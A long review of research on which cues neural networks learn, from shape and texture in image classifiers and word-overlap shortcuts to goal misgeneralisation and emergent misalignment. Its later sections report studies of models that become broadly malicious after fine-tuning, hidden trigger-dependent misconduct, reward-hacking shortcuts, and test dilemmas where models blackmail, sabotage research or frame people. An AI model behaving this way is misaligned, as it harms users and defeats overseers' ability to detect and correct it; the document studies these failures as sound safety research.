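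The new test gave sensible results for BagNet, which processes only small image patches. Its sensitivity was 0.05 to shape and 0.72 to texture. But because the two cues never appear together, the test cannot show which one a network would rely on if they conflicted. The test also uses different categories for shape and texture, each chosen because that cue is especially distinctive in it. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive categories, the expected effects of shape-focused training mostly disappeared. They add that their outlines may not capture three-dimensional form and that some shape may remain in the textures.

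Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues for relying on ratios and not fully accounting for low-level texture. The criticism about texture fits the evidence that the smoothing filter leaves much of the texture intact. The criticism about ratios is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate ratio for each cue, measured against the network's own accuracy on intact pictures, rather than a ratio of shape to texture.

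Kim and colleagues also applied both tests to ResNet-50s trained with methods they expected to increase the preference for shape, such as training on repainted pictures. Their own test showed an increase, but the suppression test did not, even for the methods that target shape most directly. This counts against the suppression test only if those methods actually improve the use of shape.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, give a reason to doubt that. They made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf, for example, in one order and an elephant in another. A network passes only if it recognises both, so ignoring texture cannot help it. Training on repainted pictures raised networks' shape bias on the old test but had little or no effect on their performance on this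 one. Such training may help a network recognise outlines, as Kim and colleagues found, without helping it recognise how the parts of an object fit together.

### What survives of the original claim

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, and that in an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur contributes 3 points to "cat" and the outline contributes 2. If an elephant's skin replaces the fur, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network classifies the image as an elephant. If the texture is removed instead, "cat" still has the higher score, 2 points to 0. This network classifies by texture whenever texture and outline conflict, but it can still recognise a cat from the outline alone.

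The texture preference that Geirhos et al. reported is real. Hermann et al. and Kim et al. both found a similar shape bias, about 20%, in ordinary ResNet-50s on the same type of images. Later experiments have also strengthened the claim that the bias comes from training. Burgert et al. argue against an inherent texture bias in convolutional networks, but Geirhos et al. had already denied that the bias was inherent.

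The conflict test does not show that these networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. Geirhos and colleagues hypothesised that texture matters more than *global* shape, and the suppression results neither clearly confirm nor clearly refute this. The basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 17% under the 3 × 3 shuffle. It lost much more when small parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues call these parts local shape, but the original experiment counted a picture of many bottles as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has an outline. Both sets of results suggest that the network depended heavily on small local patterns.

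Networks vary widely, however, in how well they recognise the arrangement of a whole object. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 of them on their rearranged pictures. A Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet labels recognised both pictures in 24% of pairs, while one of the same size trained to match images with captions did so in 78%, even though their accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same. The best networks approached human scores. The older shape-bias measure accounted for only about 41% of the variation in these results.

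A network's preference between cues can change even while its weights stay fixed. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* tested models that accept both images and text on several kinds of conflict between cues. In one, a word naming one object lay across a picture of another. Google's Gemma-4-12B followed the word in 6.6% of cases when asked a neutral question, and in 98.7% when the prompt directed it to the word. Prompts had much less effect when the coarse pattern of one picture conflicted with the fine detail of another. For that conflict, the researchers trained a few extra inputs to the vision part of the models, leaving the models' weights unchanged. With these inputs, at least 87% of answers followed the chosen cue, compared with at most 68% with prompts.

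## What have such experiments shown about language models?

Language models often learn a surface rule, such as checking whether two sentences share their words, when it fits the training examples as well as a grammatical rule does. They are more likely to learn the grammatical rule after more pretraining, or when a few training examples break the surface rule. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. Researchers fine-tune the model on sentences that fit both rules, then test it on sentences where the rules disagree. Researchers later rejected some early conclusions because they thought of a third rule that the original tests could not detect.

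### Word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models use the word-overlap shortcut described earlier to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, the standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they counted 2,158 pairs for which the shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 for which it gives the wrong one. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because a model can handle 133 of them with a separate rule about the word "not". These 133 pairs have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care".

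To test the suspicion, they generated 30,000 new pairs from 30 templates and called the collection HANS. The overlap rule is right for only half of the templates. They tested four models, from one that ignores word order to BERT. The models scored between 67% and 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS, they were nearly always right where the overlap rule was right, but mostly scored below 10% where it was wrong (guessing would give 50%). BERT correctly labeled 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and none of the pairs that swapped subject and object. The zero score came from a single training run, and the 100 copies of BERT described earlier varied widely on such swaps.

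Ninety-five online workers also found the pairs hard, but they do not seem to have used the overlap rule. They were right 77% of the time where the rule fails and 75% of the time where it works.

Other research had found that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects well, so it could have done better on HANS with the information it already had. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, all the models did very well on HANS except the one that ignores word order. That model cannot tell some of the pairs apart.

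### How much text does a model need before it prefers grammar?

A model may therefore encode grammatical information without using it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured encoding and use separately. They pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

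They then made 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing four grammatical cues with five surface cues. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", and every sentence labelled 0 had neither. In the test sentences, the two cues pointed to different labels. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical cue, and a score of −1 means it always followed the surface cue. In some versions of each task, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples, in which only the grammatical cue gave the right label. They fine-tuned models 3,471 times in total.

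When only one cue predicted the label, nearly all the models learned to use it, including most of those with little pretraining. With ambiguous data, the amount of pretraining made a large difference:

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar overtook the surface cue |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
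| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often followed grammar with none |

In one task, the largest model needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences. So learning to represent grammar took much less text than learning to rely on it. The last row is less certain than the others because it comes from one model, which other researchers had pretrained on a wider range of sources. Warstadt and colleagues also didn't test any amount of pretraining text between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

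Whether models relied on grammar also depended on the surface cue. Most relied more on grammar than on sentence length, even without counterexamples, but they relied much more on capitalised titles than on grammar.

### Cues that are easy to extract

These differences between cues suggest that a model needs fewer counterexamples when the intended cue is easy to extract. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this. To measure how easily a model extracts a cue, they trained it to detect the cue on successively larger blocks of examples, each time asking it to predict the next block. The total cost in bits is

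L = −Σ log₂ *p*(correct label)

where the sum runs over the examples and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label before training on it. A 50% probability costs one bit and a 99% probability only 0.014, so a cue that the model picks up quickly has a small total.

The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers and a small network trained from scratch. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, with a description length of about 0.4 kilobits. When the intended cue was the presence of the number 1 (0.3 kilobits), the network learned it perfectly with counterexamples to the shortcut in only 0.1% of the training data. When the intended cue was that the first and last numbers were equal (398 kilobits), the network kept using the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

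Next they fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences. One shortcut is to accept any sentence that contains "no" or "not". This works for "No student who was wrong ever resigned", which is grammatical, but fails on counterexamples such as "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", where "not" is in the wrong place to allow "ever". Across 20 pairs of a grammatical cue and a shortcut, models needed fewer counterexamples to learn to use the grammatical cue when it was easier relative to the shortcut. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the grammatical cue was the easier of the two, models used it without any counterexamples.

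This could explain BERT's results on HANS, since checking for shared words is easier than working out who did what to whom. But the measure of ease is close to what it predicts. Lovering and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights when measuring ease, and for the grammatical cues they trained it to separate counterexamples from ordinary examples. A model that learns this quickly will naturally need few counterexamples. They also acknowledge that they did not show cause and effect. The best evidence for that comes from experiments with pictures, in which Hermann and colleagues changed the size of a cue directly.

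### Learning from a single example

Pretrained models have biases learned from their training text. To isolate the biases that come from a network's design, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020, *What they do when in doubt*) trained networks from scratch on as little as one example, repeating each experiment with 100 random seeds.

In one task, the only training example turned ten *a*'s into twenty *b*'s. This example fits three rules, which are to double the number, add ten, or always write twenty *b*'s. An LSTM without attention added ten in 95% of runs. When the example instead turned twenty *a*'s into forty *b*'s, it doubled the number in 94% of runs. Transformers and convolutional networks repeated the memorised answer in every run.

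Another task seemed to show that transformers prefer the kind of nested structure found in grammar. Networks were trained on four strings of nine letters, such as *aaaabaaaa*, to give the middle letter, which was also the fifth. They could learn to find the middle letter, which treats the string as nested, or to count to the fifth. On strings of other lengths, 69% of the transformers always gave the middle letter, and all the convolutional networks always gave the fifth.

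Wilson and Frank (2023) re-examined this result in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* and noticed that the middle letter in these tests was also the rarest. They added strings where the two differ, such as *abaaa*, whose middle letter is *a* and rarest letter is *b*. On the new test, 79% of the transformers always gave the rarest letter, and none always gave the middle one. The preference for the rarest letter persisted when the training strings varied in length, and even when brackets marked the nesting.

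They found a different fault in a task about combining words. The networks learned 40 symbols and the word "thrice", which means the next symbol's output should appear three times. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained the networks on "thrice" with 6, 24 or 36 of the symbols, then tested them on the rest. A run counted as a success only if every answer was right. Convolutional networks succeeded in 75% of runs after 36 examples, compared with 13% after 24. But the test had only four items after 36 examples, compared with 16 after 24. If a network gets each item right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all four right in 75% of runs but all 16 in only 31%. Part of the apparent improvement could come from the shorter test.

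When Wilson and Frank gave every network the same test of about 50 items, only one convolutional network in 300 answered every item correctly. After enough examples, the convolutional networks still gave the intended triple more often than any other kind of answer, so they did have the preference, but it was much less consistent than it had seemed.

### Removing constructions from the training text

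Researchers can also remove a construction from the training text and test whether a network can infer it from related constructions. Wilson and Frank did this with SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands for an imaginary robot, such as "jump twice", into lists of actions.

In one version, Wilson and Frank removed every combination that included "jump", so the networks saw the word only on its own. Only convolutional networks could then handle any combinations with "jump", and they handled few. In the other version, they removed only the commands that applied "twice" or "thrice" to jumping. The networks still saw "jump" combined with other words, and all the designs got most of the missing commands right. Oddly, they did worse on "jump twice" than on longer commands such as "jump opposite right twice". Wilson and Frank suggest that the networks had trouble with pairs of words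 that never appeared next to each other in training.

An incomplete edit to the training data can create a new shortcut. In a further experiment, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added most types of HANS pairs to BERT's training data but withheld a few. BERT did well on some withheld types, including sentences that opened with words like "certainly" or "probably". But it got every withheld pair wrong when a passive sentence, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", was followed by a true conclusion. The training data still contained passives followed by false conclusions, so BERT had probably learned to answer no whenever it saw a passive. Partial exposure had a similar effect on Dasgupta and colleagues' networks.

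### Does a model that predicts orbits use Newton's laws?

The experiments so far test which of two or three rules a model has learned for one task. A model trained to predict sequences might also have learned something more general about what produces them. Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those paths with forces, which also apply to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits had also learned about the forces behind them.

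Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. They then used an "inductive bias probe", which tests what a model learns from new data. The frozen probes described earlier instead test what a model's internal activity contains.

The method is easiest to follow with the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Suppose someone labels every board 0 or 1 at random, and a model sees 100 sequences with their labels. If the model thinks of a game in terms of its board, it should give the same answer for two sequences that end in the same board. It should not tend to give the same answer for sequences that end in different ones. Vafa and colleagues repeat this with 100 random labellings, fine-tuning a new copy of the model each time, and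 compute two scores:

respecting the state = P(same answer | same board)

distinguishing the state = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

Both measures are rescaled so that an uninformative model scores 0 and an ideal model scores 1. Both are needed because a model that outputs 1 for every input respects the state perfectly but does not distinguish between any boards.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues measured how much a model's answers differed between orbits, and compared this with how much the answers differed for a reference learner that received the true state. The transformer did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

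They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and then searched for the equation that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different meaningless equation for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), did not include the distance. The search itself worked, because it found Newton's law all five times when applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true state.

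### What did the models learn instead?

In Othello, nearly all the moves that the pretrained models predicted were legal. But the transformer's probe scores were no better than those of the same network without pretraining. The last column shows how often each could learn to say which player had more pieces on the board:

| Transformer | Respecting the state | Distinguishing the state | Learning who has more pieces |
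|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Pretrained | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

Vafa and colleagues found that the pretrained models tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves, which makes sense because pretraining only required predicting legal moves. The last column suggests that the transformer had still learned a lot about the board that it could use on a new task. A low probe score therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about the state.

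Another, more specific explanation for the transformer's failure on orbits is how its input encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own random code rather than an ordinary number, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained model had recovered only a rough map of space from these codes. Without a good map, it could not compute the distances in Newton's law.

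They trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a transformer could see. With only two, it can predict the next position by working out the acceleration **a**, since over a short interval Δ*t*

**r**_next ≈ 2**r**_now − **r**_previous + **a**Δ*t*²

With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used frozen probes to look for both kinds of information. An R² of 1 means that a probe could read the quantity perfectly:

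| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The number of positions given to the transformer, a setting that has nothing to do with gravity, thus determined whether its method was more like Newton's or more like Kepler's. The transformers given more positions were more like Kepler and also predicted orbits more accurately, so someone choosing by test score would have picked one of them.

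This explains part of the original failure but does not overturn the finding. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on a planet's position. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass, and two positions are not enough to determine it. Frozen probes also cannot show whether a model would use forces on a new task, which the inductive bias probe tests.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller test to three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 values. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

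### Prompts and reasoning models

Easily extracted cues have also proved important in later work with other kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same preference for them in models that learn from rewards instead of correct answers.

Language models also show inductive biases when they learn from prompts. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples in the prompt instead of the training data. GPT-3 clearly favored some interpretations over others, for example labeling texts by sentiment rather than topic.

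*Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models with more weights and more pretraining data generally, but not always, relied less on shortcuts. Of two models trained on many tasks, Flan-T5 relied on shortcuts almost as little as people do, while T0 relied on them more than models fine-tuned on biased data. Models that scored better on data from a different source did not always rely less on shortcuts.

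Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can still take shortcuts. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) tested models on computing (*a* − *b*) × *c* by subtracting first, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around at 38, so that 38 counts as 0. If *c* is 0, the answer is always 0, and if *c* is 19, the answer is 0 half the time, so a model can often guess it without subtracting. Throughout training, models skipped the intermediate step more often on problems that offered such a shortcut.

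Other researchers plant shortcuts in the training of existing models. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), the correct answer to each mathematics problem was also the problem's index number, so a model could earn its reward by copying the number. The paper proposes detecting such shortcuts by how early a model settles on an answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) studies a model that reasons in its internal activity rather than in words. The correct answers to its training questions favour particular options. These studies create new shortcuts rather than repeating the HANS test, so they cannot show whether current models still rely on word overlap.

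A planted cue can also change which tools a model uses. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent on a mixture of factual questions and mathematics problems, which it could answer with the help of web searches or code. The researchers added a meaningless web-index label to factual questions in training, and the agent learned to search when it saw the label. Adding the label to mathematics problems raised the paper's measure of unnecessary searches by 19.9 on one test set and 39.2 on another.

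In the reverse experiment, code-related cues in the mathematics problems did not lead the agent to run much unnecessary code on factual questions, although the cues were just as unevenly distributed. During training, the agent had improved steadily at factual questions but hardly at all at mathematics, so it may have had little success with code to associate with the cues. If so, the same cues should lead to more unnecessary code in an agent that does improve at mathematics.

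## Can such experiments show what goals and habits a system has acquired?

Such experiments can only partly show what goals and habits a system has acquired. A test in which two goals call for different actions can show that a system is not pursuing the goal its designers rewarded, and further tests can rule out some of the alternatives. But other goals that nobody has thought of may fit the same behaviour. The clearest results come from game-playing agents that ran past the object that had earned them rewards in training. Results from language models are harder to interpret. Some models trained to write insecure code also give malicious answers to unrelated questions, but how often depends heavily on the model, the training data and the wording of the test.

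### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The same rewards can fit several goals, just as the same labelled pictures can fit several rules. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so an agent that just went right earned as much as one that looked for the coin.

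The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can bring about bad outcomes that an incompetent one could not.

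An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. In a rerun of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59.13% might have looked like evidence that the agent usually went after the coin.

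Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of just 2% made agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares raised that likelihood further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic result and also reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

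Small variations in training did not always help. In another game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, agents still used the location as a guide. They stopped only when the region was quite large, probably because the corner remained a good guess as long as the cheese was near it.

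In a third game, the stand-in was a useful step towards the reward. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

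### From behaviour to a goal

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not looking for coins. It might have been going right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which rules out the wall as its destination.

The agent was trained with two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The actor had learned to go right, but the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. It would therefore be misleading to speak of a single goal for the whole system.

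The general problem can be stated with Bayes' rule. If τ is the path an agent takes and R is a possible goal, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

where P(R) is how plausible the goal was beforehand. If two goals make a path equally likely, observing that path leaves their relative odds unchanged. That is the case on the original levels, where going right and fetching the coin lead to much the same path.

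Langosco and colleagues use a related calculation to check whether an agent's behaviour is directed at any goal. They compare how likely its path is under a range of possible goals with how likely it is under a range of fixed rules with no goal. On a small grid, the method gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent heading for the old location of its target was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else, the probability was 0.07.

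But every candidate goal in this test was a particular square on the grid, so the method could not have identified a goal such as "keep going right". Like the tests of grammar that missed the rarest-letter rule, it can only choose among explanations that somebody has listed. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

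To study what goals and habits a language model has acquired, researchers look for changes in how it answers questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The user had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing like this. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior that conflicts with human values.

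They used two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe:

| Dataset | Request | Answer | Broad misconduct in the original tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming task | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same tasks | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a stated legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

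The secure set shows that further training on code does not always have this effect. The educational set has the same answers as the insecure set, so the flawed code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on the intention the answers imply, since only the insecure set shows an assistant harming a user who had asked for ordinary help.

Dubiński and colleagues later found a gap in the second control. They reworded the test questions to resemble the educational training data, for instance by saying that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational set then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, the rate was only 0.3%, so the original conclusion holds up fairly well there. In GPT-4.1, the educational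 framing had partly hidden the misaligned behavior instead of preventing it.

The same researchers found that mixing harmless data into the training set can also hide misalignment. In one experiment, they trained models on recipes that were poisonous if they contained fish and safe if not. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions. When GPT-4o was instructed to write its answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with only a fifth insecure code.

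A model can have a habit that appears only when part of the prompt resembles its training data, just as a network can rely on a cue that a particular test never includes.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The rate of misaligned answers in the original study depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a new test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse.

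The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it with both random seeds tested, and three more showed it with one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models, by Dickson, in which the rate was well under 1%. That study also found more misconduct after training on the educational set than in the original models.

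Training on bad advice has a more reliable effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set produced broad misconduct, but matching sets of correct answers did not. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found misconduct in all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice. But this result is less surprising, because a test about harm and safety is much closer to medical advice than to code.

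Smaller details, such as the length of the answers in the training data, can also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misconduct almost at once, but this was mostly an effect of answer length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Wang and colleagues had also reported a quick recovery, after about 120 examples of secure code, and it would be worth checking whether answer length contributed there too.

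Misconduct is also hard to measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual tests can fail to separate it from a loss of ability, and that the tests' results change with the questions, the grading model and the threshold for counting an answer as bad. They measured eight kinds of misconduct separately and found that models with similar overall rates could behave quite differently. Such similarity is therefore weak evidence that two models have acquired the same habit.

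### Has the model acquired an evil character?

One explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-behaved models worsened more, which fits this account, although they note that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly using a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this version about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

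They propose instead that the model already represents various characters, learned from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. To look for these, they split the model's internal activity into many components and found which became more active after fine-tuning. One component responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the component and observed the effect.

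They also showed that the models had not merely copied a malicious style from the training answers. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers, and its only feedback was a numerical reward for wrong ones. It also became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

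In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the training data explain more of emergent misalignment than a change in the model's character does. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training data. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to the training data by this measure tended to draw the most malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They also rewrote each dataset, turning advice into code or code into advice while keeping the content the same, which cut the rate of misconduct by about half on average.

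They then tested whether different training sets produce the same internal change. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction of activity associated with misconduct reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Misconduct with the same label can therefore have different internal causes.

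Their case against the character explanation is weaker. When they told models to act evil, the average correlation between distance and malice was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the models differed widely, with a correlation of −0.66 in one and +0.69 in another. An instruction to be evil also applies to every question, whereas a character learned from examples might appear only in situations like those examples. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results this way, as "conditional personas". On that reading, similarity to the training data predicts when the character appears, and the two explanations are compatible.

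### Why not learn only the narrow habit?

A model could fit the insecure-code data by writing insecure code and behaving normally otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that training reaches a general solution, in which the model misbehaves broadly, much more easily than this narrow one, based on how efficient and stable each solution is. Scimeca and colleagues explained networks' preference for colour in a similar way, arguing that some solutions are easier to find among the possible weights.

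In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for a narrow solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with several schedules for how the size of the weight updates changed during training. They found no run that fit the training data at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on general questions. In most cases, misconduct increased as the fit to the training data improved. The search varied only the schedule, so a different training method might still find a narrow solution.

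Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by stopping training early. In seven training runs that ended in misconduct, the models had on average learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before their general conduct became measurably worse. In five of the seven, stopping before that decline kept at least 90% of the skill. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result if the models continued to fit the training data more closely after mastering the skill. Stopping early did not work for medical advice, where misconduct appeared before the models had learned 90% of the skill.

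Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if the test showed no statistically significant harm, so they could have missed a small effect. They also tried prompts designed to bring out misconduct. With these prompts, one of the two most affected models, when stopped early, did no worse than a version trained on secure code, but the other behaved much like its fully trained version. Early stopping had apparently made the second model's habit less visible without removing it.

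### Teaching reasons as well as actions

The same uncertainty arises when developers try to teach good conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model, acting as an agent, could get what it wanted by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of conversation and measured how often it did one of these things. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

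| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with less than 1/28 as much text, even though the AI in it only talks to a user and never has to choose an action itself. It also led to better conduct on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Someone who looked only at the blackmail test would have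 overestimated how much its conduct had improved.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing a model good actions without the reasons for them is often not enough. Several controls support this. They repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each set and got similar results, so the number of conversations was not the cause. The models also could not have learned the right answers from the published dilemmas, because Anthropic finished the models' original training before it published them.

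But the better answers may have differed in other ways, such as their length or how carefully they treated the problem. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. That step improved both the reasoning and the general quality of the answers, so its effect does not show how much the reasoning contributed.

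Another experiment suggests that the good behavior depended partly on the name Claude. In a version of the research-sabotage test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as the opening of a story and using what it had learned about AIs from fiction. They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and on new stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

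OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little difference on more realistic tests. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Training copies of the same model on each company's documents, then giving them the same later training, would show whether the documents account for the difference.

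## Do results from small experiments hold for large models?

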